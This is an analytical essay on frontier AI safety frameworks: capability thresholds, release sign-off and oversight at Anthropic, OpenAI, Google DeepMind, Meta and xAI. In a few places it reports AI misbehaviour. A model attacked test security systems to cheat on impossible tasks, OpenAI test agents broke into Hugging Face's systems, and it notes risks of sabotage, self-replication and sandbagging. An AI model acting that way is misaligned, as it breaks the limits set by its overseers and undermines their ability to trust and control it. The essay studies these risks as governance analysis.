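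Vague rules can give more power to the people who apply them. Rakova and colleagues cite research by Bamberger and Mulligan on corporate privacy, which found that ambiguous outside requirements could lead firms to rely on their own privacy specialists, giving those specialists more autonomy and power. But Bamberger and Mulligan also concluded that such work needed pressure from outside the firm, and there was little outside pressure behind the early AI principles.

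In his December 2024 essay, Karnofsky argues for publishing early rules even though he expects them to often be wrong. He recommends rough "if-then commitments", conditional rules of the kind found in frontier safety frameworks. A company tries out a commitment, sees what fails and revises it, as it would a software product. Karnofsky rejects both halting AI development and putting off rules until risk management matures, because that could take decades.

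Companies presented their first frameworks as provisional. Google DeepMind called its framework "exploratory", OpenAI labelled its own "Beta", and Anthropic described its commitments as a "current best guess". Karnofsky thought the likely alternative to a rough commitment was to do little until the risks became much clearer, by which time dangerous models might already exist. He therefore urged critics to focus less on the rigour of a first version and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list. Governments cannot revise rules as easily, because every change to a statute needs a new political agreement. He suggested, as one option, that governments require companies to publish risk practices with certain features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to the companies.

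Karnofsky's essay argues for provisional rules, and it gives little support to keeping documents separate from release decisions. Once a company adopts an if-then commitment, a release depends on a finding, even if the company later changes the threshold. Karnofsky disclosed with the essay that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

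The comparison with software is imperfect because a company learns within days that users dislike a feature, but may not learn that a safeguard against a rare catastrophe was too weak until the catastrophe happens. Revision was also slow. Karnofsky himself noted in December 2024 that companies had made few public updates and that many had not published a framework.

A larger difficulty is that a company can revise a rule because it has become inconvenient, and counting revisions does not distinguish these changes from improvements. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* raises the question of what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. In response, an Anthropic spokesperson cited the company's process for changes, in which the board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as independent.

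The same problem arises if a company redraws a threshold as its models approach it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers rules that someone might have written in 2020, such as a duty to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people. It argues that models have now met or nearly met those conditions, and that companies should act as though they had made the commitments. A supporter of revising thresholds could reply that those written in 2020 would have been crude. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company moved a threshold because it learned something or because it wanted to release the model.

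In his September 2024 paper, Karnofsky wrote that voluntary commitments would not be enough to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he hoped that outside audits and regulation would follow within a few years.

By February 2026 Karnofsky was at Anthropic and supported version 3.0, which moved away from hard commitments. Anthropic presented the new version as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Karnofsky now regards the earlier strategy of specific commitments as a mistake. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of Karnofsky's post questioned whether his position was consistent with his 2024 paper on if-then commitments.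 The change could be the kind of learning he had recommended, but it also shows that repeated revisions can leave a company with a looser rule than it started with.

### What better drafting can change

Vague wording is the only cause that better drafting can remove entirely, because a company can always specify a trigger, a required action and a decision-maker. Drafting can also address part of the ownership problem by requiring an early review and giving a named officer the power to refuse a launch, but executives still have to support that officer when a refusal threatens the launch date.

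Even if nobody has invented a test that would settle the question, a document can specify what staff should do when the evidence is unclear. For example, it can require stronger safeguards once existing tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near. Karnofsky calls this safety margin a "buffer".

A company that delays a release loses revenue, and a rival may release first, however the company's safety document is worded. More precise wording also increases the company's legal exposure. Companies will have less reason to avoid firm commitments if the law imposes the same duties on their competitors, or if customers refuse to buy from developers that avoid such commitments.

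## Capability thresholds and the safeguards they require

Under the frontier safety frameworks that companies began to publish in September 2023, if a model can do X, the company must have safeguards Y in place before it takes step Z. X is a capability threshold, a specified level of dangerous ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Y might be filters that block such requests, or security good enough to stop criminals from stealing the weights. Z can be public release, use by the company's own staff, or further training. To follow the rule, a company has to find out what a model can do before it takes the step, which makes the framework part of the release process. How much the rule restrains the company depends on the wording of X and Y.

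### From the first RSP to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. As GovAI describes it, the policy defined levels of capability and the measures Anthropic would need at each level to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic called these sets of measures AI Safety Levels (ASLs), after laboratory biosafety levels. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level. Unlike OpenAI's Charter promise to assist a rival close to AGI, this commitment depended on something Anthropic's staff could test in their own models.

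OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). Under the framework, OpenAI rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. OpenAI could therefore still release a dangerous model if safeguards lowered its rating to medium or below.

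Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, released in May 2024, sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, which describe the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm. The company aimed to test its models each time their effective computing power (raw computing power adjusted for better methods) grew sixfold, and after every three months of progress in further training.

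A few days later, at a summit hosted by the South Korean and British governments in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risks below those thresholds.

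That last promise went well beyond the 2023 White House commitments, under which companies had to test a model and report on it but did not have to act on any particular result. However, each signatory chose its own thresholds and judged whether its own safeguards were adequate. A company could make the extreme case unlikely by setting its thresholds high, and the text included no penalty for a breach.

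The Seoul summit did spread the format. Most of the twelve companies on METR's list published their first frameworks after it, and most of the frameworks cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The frameworks follow the Seoul text less closely on stopping work, as METR's count of halting conditions showed.

### Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 and 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, is a good example of a firm version of the conditional rule. It set two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI research.

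A model reached the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic then had to meet its ASL-3 standards for both deployment and security. The deployment standard required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts to misuse the ability, and the security standard required protecting the weights against thieves other than states. A model reached the upper threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

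The lower research threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, the company had to meet the ASL-3 security standard and write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. The upper threshold was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI development, which required at least enough security to stop state-backed thieves.

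The policy also required Anthropic's staff to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. If they could not, including when tests were inconclusive, the company would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply stronger safeguards. The company had to run full tests when a model's effective computing power had grown at least fourfold since the last full assessment, or when six months of improvements in further training and prompting had accumulated.

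For the two research thresholds, Anthropic first used an easier test of whether a model could independently carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic considered failing this test enough to rule out both thresholds. A pass would trigger tests for the thresholds themselves.

Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 standards that it expected its upper weapons threshold to require. It promised only to write them before training or deploying a model that reached the threshold. It set no threshold for cyberattacks, which it listed as an ability needing further study, with tests either before or after deployment. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not implement immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", which allowed measures short of a halt.

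Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, still has thresholds, but for each one Anthropic now lists the safeguards it plans to implement whatever its competitors do and, separately, those it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

What Anthropic recommends for developers differs greatly from what it commits to itself for novel chemical and biological weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace one of the few hundred specialists worldwide whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its model will not make such an attack significantly more likely. It thinks this would probably require security close to the fourth of the five levels defined by the research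 organisation RAND. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats. It therefore now promises less at this level than it expected in 2025 to need, although the current and 2025 thresholds are not identical.

The research threshold has also changed. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress becomes twice as fast and automation is a plausible cause.

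"Twice as fast" here means making two years' progress in one, compared with the fastest progress sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, so the effective scale of their models grows 9-fold (3 × 3). Over two such years it grows 81-fold (9 × 9), so a developer that doubled its rate of progress would achieve an 81-fold increase in a single year.

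This is a much higher bar than automating one junior researcher. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 and dropped the low and medium ratings, which had not affected its decisions. It kept two levels, High and Critical. A model is rated High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is rated Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

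| Area | High | What OpenAI requires at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production of a regulated or new biological threat without people |
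| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Strong security, safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use | Exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal |
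| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Strong security | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

At the Critical threshold in any of the three areas, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

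OpenAI tracks an ability at these levels only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It decided persuasion did not qualify and moved it out of the framework. Nuclear weapons became a "research category", meaning OpenAI studies the danger but has set no threshold for it. The same is true of a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, undermine its safeguards, or deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI's separate framework for regulators is broader in places, and lists harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks it covers.

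Because OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline for biology and chemistry, small improvements across successive models add up. If it instead compared each new model with the best tools on the market, a series of small improvements might never count as meaningful help, because each model would add only a little to the last. However, OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards under certain conditions if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones.

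### Five frameworks compared

The table covers version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, version 2 of both OpenAI's and Meta's, and the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's and xAI's. Google DeepMind and xAI may have changed theirs since then.

| Company | Thresholds | Risk areas | What crossing a threshold blocks | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Named abilities or uses, such as automated research in key fields | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems, automated research | Nothing unconditionally; the company lists safeguards it will maintain | "Will" for its own safeguards, "should" for the industry's |
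| OpenAI (April 2025) | High and Critical | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | High: release and, for cybersecurity, large-scale internal use. Critical: further development | "Require" and "halt", but only until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Critical Capability Levels | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Release and, for some research abilities, large-scale internal use, until a review of the safety case | Firm on the review; security levels are recommendations |
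| Meta (version 2) | High and Critical, above "moderate or lower" | Chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, loss of control | High: release. Critical: release and further development | "Only if" |
| xAI (August 2025) | Limits on test scores | Malicious use, loss of control | Release | Numerical "risk acceptance criteria" |

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists catastrophic outcomes and, for each, scenarios that could lead to it. In one scenario, an AI system finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, and does so at far lower cost. Meta assesses the model before adding safeguards. If releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any scenario, the model is rated High, and Meta may release it only after validated safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. The model is rated Critical if continued development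 could itself contribute substantially to a scenario. It is also rated Critical if release would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned form of release.

Meta's wording for Critical models is inconsistent. The table of thresholds allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but the explanation below it requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also promises to protect the weights of Critical models as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", though it does not add this qualification for the less dangerous High level. A manager under pressure to continue training could rely on the looser phrases.

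xAI's framework has the most exact numbers. For example, xAI would accept a model for deployment if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries and gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone with access to the model and the questions could check these results. But a precise threshold can still measure the wrong thing or permit too much. The first limit measures how often the model refuses, which depends on the questions xAI chooses, and a model that lies in 49 percent of cases would satisfy the second.

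### From definition to obligation: Critical cyber capability

OpenAI first applied its Critical level for cybersecurity to a model, Astra, in September 2026. A model meets the definition if it can use tools to find unknown flaws of all severities and develop working attacks on them (zero-day exploits) in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also meets the definition if it can devise a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

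The definition does not give a number for "many" or list the protections that make a system "hardened". "Without human intervention" is also open to interpretation, since someone has to choose a target and connect the model to its tools.

OpenAI's staff therefore had to decide what evidence would be enough. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), they began with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws, and Astra scored 100 percent. The company was concerned that Astra might have seen the problems during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra ran its own code much more often than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two unreported flaws in the process.

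Both tests supplied a known flaw, so they measured skill at building attacks better than skill at finding new flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

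On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical capability. On 1 September, it concluded from all the evidence that Astra met the threshold. The expert tests it described involved one browser and one operating system, so the company had to infer that the ability extended to "many" systems. The inference seems reasonable, because browsers and operating systems are among the most carefully defended software in common use. OpenAI made the cautious judgement, but a company determined to avoid the stricter duties could have argued that two systems do not count as "many". OpenAI also summarised the threshold as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy than a complete absence of human intervention.

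The finding led to two obligations. The first was to halt development, which OpenAI had said it would do until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The length of such a halt depends on how soon the company writes a standard it considers adequate. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached this level. It had not yet done so on 18 August 2026, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework and described new security and monitoring requirements. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. This satisfied the rule only if those controls amounted to a specified Critical standard, and OpenAI made that judgement itself.

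The second obligation was to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. OpenAI considered whether attackers might misuse Astra and whether Astra might take unauthorised actions. To test for misuse, its staff tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for unauthorised actions, they gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

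Those are large improvements, but OpenAI's framework does not specify how large they have to be. At a refusal rate of 91.5 percent, about one forbidden request in twelve got past the model's own refusals, leaving other filters and monitoring to stop it. Under the framework, staff choose a measure of effectiveness for each safeguard and a level it must reach, but they make these choices for each deployment. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had promised "stronger requirements" for what sufficient minimisation means. Those requirements make staff list the routes to harm, match safeguards to each and assess the risk that remains, but an outsider cannot learn from them how much remaining risk is too much.

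### How the frameworks score against risk management practice

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, reduces them, and governs the whole process. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent.

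The researchers also calculated that a company would score 52 percent if it matched the best practice in any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion. The highest-scoring company could therefore gain 17 percentage points by copying what competitors already do, which makes it harder to argue that those practices are impractical. Earning the remaining 48 points would require measures that none of the twelve frameworks fully includes.

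Nearly all the companies had the same serious gaps. They generally did not quantify how much risk they would accept, specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development, or search systematically for unknown risks.

The percentages depend on which criteria the researchers chose and how they weighted them, so 35 percent does not mean that a company controls about a third of its risk. The study also graded what companies had written, and a company with a thin document may behave more carefully than one with a thorough one. Some of the documents, including Anthropic's, have changed since.

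### Are the thresholds too vague or too late?

One of critics' two main complaints about the frameworks is that a company can interpret its thresholds and safeguards however it likes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't fully specify the level of assurance OpenAI needs. The analysis also raises concerns about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity, and notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. Cybersecurity is the only area in which High capability directly triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. In the other areas, OpenAI lists a report on such safeguards only as a "potential response".

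The Astra case supports part of this criticism. The definition was clear enough that OpenAI looked for a particular kind of evidence, and the finding had consequences. But OpenAI interpreted its own wording at each step, and a reader of the framework in 2025 could not have predicted which controls would be sufficient.

The other complaint is that a threshold may trigger safeguards only once the danger has arrived. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is a clear example. One of its two indicators is met when a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks by OpenAI's estimate, and that pace lasts for several months. If OpenAI relied on this indicator, it could go through three or more generations of models before the duty to halt applied. OpenAI calls this the lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research agent, but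 the company would need a reliable test for such an agent.

Developers have answered both complaints, partly by conceding them. Anthropic writes that AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in great detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety and choose how to achieve it. Anthropic admits that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

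A decision tied to a single score also carries a technical risk, because the test may be flawed. ExploitBench, for example, would have been a poor trigger for Astra because the model might have been exposed to the answers beforehand. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, then uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to make the final finding. This protects against a flawed test, but it also gives a company room to dismiss valid results.

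Meta has a different reason for not publishing the full steps of its threat scenarios or the abilities needed to complete them. It is still working out how to balance transparency with security. A detailed account of how a model could help with a biological weapon could be useful to someone trying to make one. Companies could still show such details to government specialists or outside auditors, so this risk is a better reason for keeping them from the public than for leaving the thresholds undefined.

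A company can act before a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic did this in 2025 by treating a model as over the threshold whenever staff could not show that it was well below. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. It imposed extra monitoring on Astra as soon as it could no longer rule out Critical capability, more than three weeks before the final finding. These margins help only if testers notice in time that a model is nearing the threshold. They are also harder to apply where the threshold describes an effect that nobody can observe until it has begun, such as faster progress across a whole company.

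In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed thresholds that several companies would share. It suggested basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, together with other tests. Before moving past each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. OpenAI thinks the conditions for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Companies could calculate perplexity long before anyone tests a model's weapons-related capabilities, so they could learn sooner that it was nearing a threshold. But perplexity reflects general ability, so a model could be unusually good at something dangerous without reaching a threshold. OpenAI accepts that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

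## Test evidence, sign-off and the power to stop a release

A capability threshold affects a release only if somebody decides that the model has crossed it. Somebody must then judge whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI and Anthropic, specialists write up the evidence and senior executives make the final decision. Directors can step in at both companies, but their powers differ between the two, and they may learn of a decision only after the executives have made it.

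### From test results to a launch at OpenAI

OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing report already covers the safeguards for that risk. This includes every frontier model the company plans to release. It also includes agents that only staff will use, if they are a substantial advance, and major changes to a model already on sale, such as letting customers train it further on their own data. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders from different departments, decides whether the framework applies.

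Staff begin with automated tests. To find out what a determined attacker could get from the model, they run it at its highest settings, with the best available tools, in a version that rarely refuses requests. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because people often find better ways to use a model after its release.

The staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the SAG, which can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive might involve attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by an outside organisation. OpenAI uses outside testers only when it thinks a deployment warrants them and suitable ones are available.

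For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report covering the safeguards against each route to harm, the remaining risk and any weaknesses in the evidence. OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse safeguards it has already tested. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI tells the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. A group that follows this instruction will usually look for conditions that would let the launch go ahead.

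OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The company's leadership also chooses the SAG's chair, who has the last word within the group, and appoints its members for one-year terms. Members who object too often may not be reappointed. The leadership can also decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". This rule reasonably prevents advisers from holding up a launch indefinitely by failing to reach a view, but it also allows an executive to launch a model without any recommendation. As a modest check, OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations.

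Under OpenAI's framework, the SAG reviews the reports for every deployment in scope. In a more recent account, from November 2026, OpenAI wrote that a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, but that the findings "may be reviewed" with the SAG. The looser wording may refer only to routine decisions, but OpenAI did not specify which decisions staff can make without the group.

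The board has authority over the executives. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported that the first version of the framework already gave directors a veto. OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee of the board in May 2024. Shortly before the Paris summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) stated that the committee could delay a release until it had resolved its safety concerns. Under the current framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one. These powers work only if directors learn of a problem before the launch, or soon enough afterwards for a reversal to help.

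### What OpenAI's safety committee can stop

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and obtained promises from OpenAI in return for not opposing it.

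Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), directors of OpenAI's for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority. Disputes over the agreement would go to a court in San Francisco.

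The committee can therefore stop a model's release because of a danger for which OpenAI has set no threshold, or because it doubts a finding that the model is below a threshold. But the agreement does not oblige the committee to stop any release, even if the model has crossed a threshold and has weak safeguards.

An approval right is also potentially stronger than the board's power under the framework to reverse a decision, because a launch that needs approval has to wait for the committee, while a decision that the board can only reverse takes effect unless the board objects. How much this matters depends on which decisions count as "safety and security", and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, called the nonprofit's oversight of the company unusual and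 said that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee.

There is some evidence that the committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes him as saying the committee had also caused delays "many other times" by asking for information before its final review. Kolter said the company had not pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that OpenAI's directors affect release dates. The testimony does not show whether the committee would refuse a release outright or how the company would respond, and outsiders do not know which models the committee delayed or why.

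Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee is independent enough. In September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the other committee members oversaw a company they helped to run. OpenAI had promised both states to reduce the overlap. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the company's board within a year. By September, ten months after the restructuring, OpenAI had not named the second such director. It had added two new directors to both boards, and each ran a company that was an OpenAI customer.

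The campaign also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff. The committee can ask the company for help, because the company must give the nonprofit reasonable resources. Kolter can also attend every meeting of the company's board and receive the same information as its directors. But if the committee depends on the company for its evidence, it may not know what to ask for.

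In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation. The decision to continue the tests did not involve a release, so a committee that reviewed only launches would have missed it. However, the agreement's wording on safety and security appears broad enough to cover that decision.

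Not For Private Gain, which opposes OpenAI's restructuring, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the company's original proposal, partly because the nonprofit could halt a release (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

OpenAI has not updated its documents to reflect these changes. The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025 and does not mention that the committee now belongs to the nonprofit or that it has an approval right. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. The separate framework for regulators, published in May 2026, refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment. For the European Union, OpenAI assigns oversight of systemic risk to the board of its Irish subsidiary.

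### How Anthropic approves a release

Anthropic's process once resembled OpenAI's more closely. In October 2024, Anthropic introduced capability reports and safeguards reports for individual models. OpenAI adopted the same two reports six months later and acknowledged the similarity. Since February 2026, Anthropic's main document has been the periodic risk report.

In-house specialists draft a risk report, then other staff look for gaps and weak methods, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Under version 3.4 of the policy, these two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for deployment or development. Anthropic then sends their decision, the report and the internal comments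 to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, has the right to elect a majority of the board.

Under the policy, the board and the trust normally hear of a decision after the executives have made it, with one exception. Even if Anthropic thinks that AI systems across the industry pose a high risk, it may argue that its own models add little to the danger because other developers' models already exist. When this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

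It makes sense to require more approval here, since any developer in a race can argue that its competitors have already created the risk. But somebody first has to decide whether that argument played a "major" role, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose decision would otherwise be final.

Individual development and deployment decisions also need the officer's approval, so the officer can formally block a release by refusing approval. The chief executive can block a risk report in the same way. The policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. In practice, an officer who works for the company may find it hard to resist its chief executive. Anthropic's board could intervene under its ordinary authority over management, but the policy contains no procedure for reversing a release.

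Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them must receive the risk report without redactions, and staff with ordinary clearance receive a version with as few redactions as possible. Employees can report a suspected breach to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

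Because the risk report appears every three to six months, staff may approve a model before the next report analyses it. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising an extra analysis for significantly more capable public models. If the company determines that a model used only by its staff poses a significantly greater risk, it has 30 days from then to publish an analysis. The next full report must also discuss whether internal deployments made since the last one still appear reasonable, which could help the company learn from mistakes but comes too late to prevent them.

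The evidence in these reports has also become harder to interpret. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not crossed the policy's lower threshold for automating AI research. But it admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore wrote a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. When test results are inconclusive, the executives who approve the release rely more on the judgement of the colleagues who wrote the report.

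### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's policy provides for outside experts to check that judgement. The reviewer receives a risk report with almost nothing removed and publishes an assessment covering whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees, and what else would reduce the risks. The reviewer also comments on whether the company's redactions are justified. Unlike the yearly check on whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, this review lets the reviewer dispute the report's conclusions.

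Anthropic excludes organisations with a financial interest in it and individual reviewers who have close personal relationships with its staff. It also aims to avoid groups whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with AI companies. Reviewers must keep certain information confidential, such as a model's design and size, but can otherwise publish their concerns, including complaints about how Anthropic conducted the review.

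A full review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the report is "significantly redacted", meaning that an outside researcher could not judge the company's conclusions from the public version. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The redaction condition is harder for executives to avoid, because it is met if any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust considers the report significantly redacted.

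In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the choice of reviewers and to request a review without waiting for a model to reach the threshold. A review that the trust requests may be private.

Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the officer have normally approved the report, and the company may have released the model. A critical review could still embarrass Anthropic, persuade its staff or change the next decision, but reviewers cannot delay a launch. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this. It calls the arrangement an experiment because no organisation has an established procedure for such work.

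### Google DeepMind and a comparison

Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level can go on general release only after an appropriate corporate governance body, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, finds the safety case adequate. This requirement gives the council more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group has. But the framework does not establish that the council is independent of Google's management, and it gives no outside body a role in the decision.

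| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises? | Safety Advisory Group | In-house specialists, other staff and sometimes outsiders | Staff who prepare the safety case |
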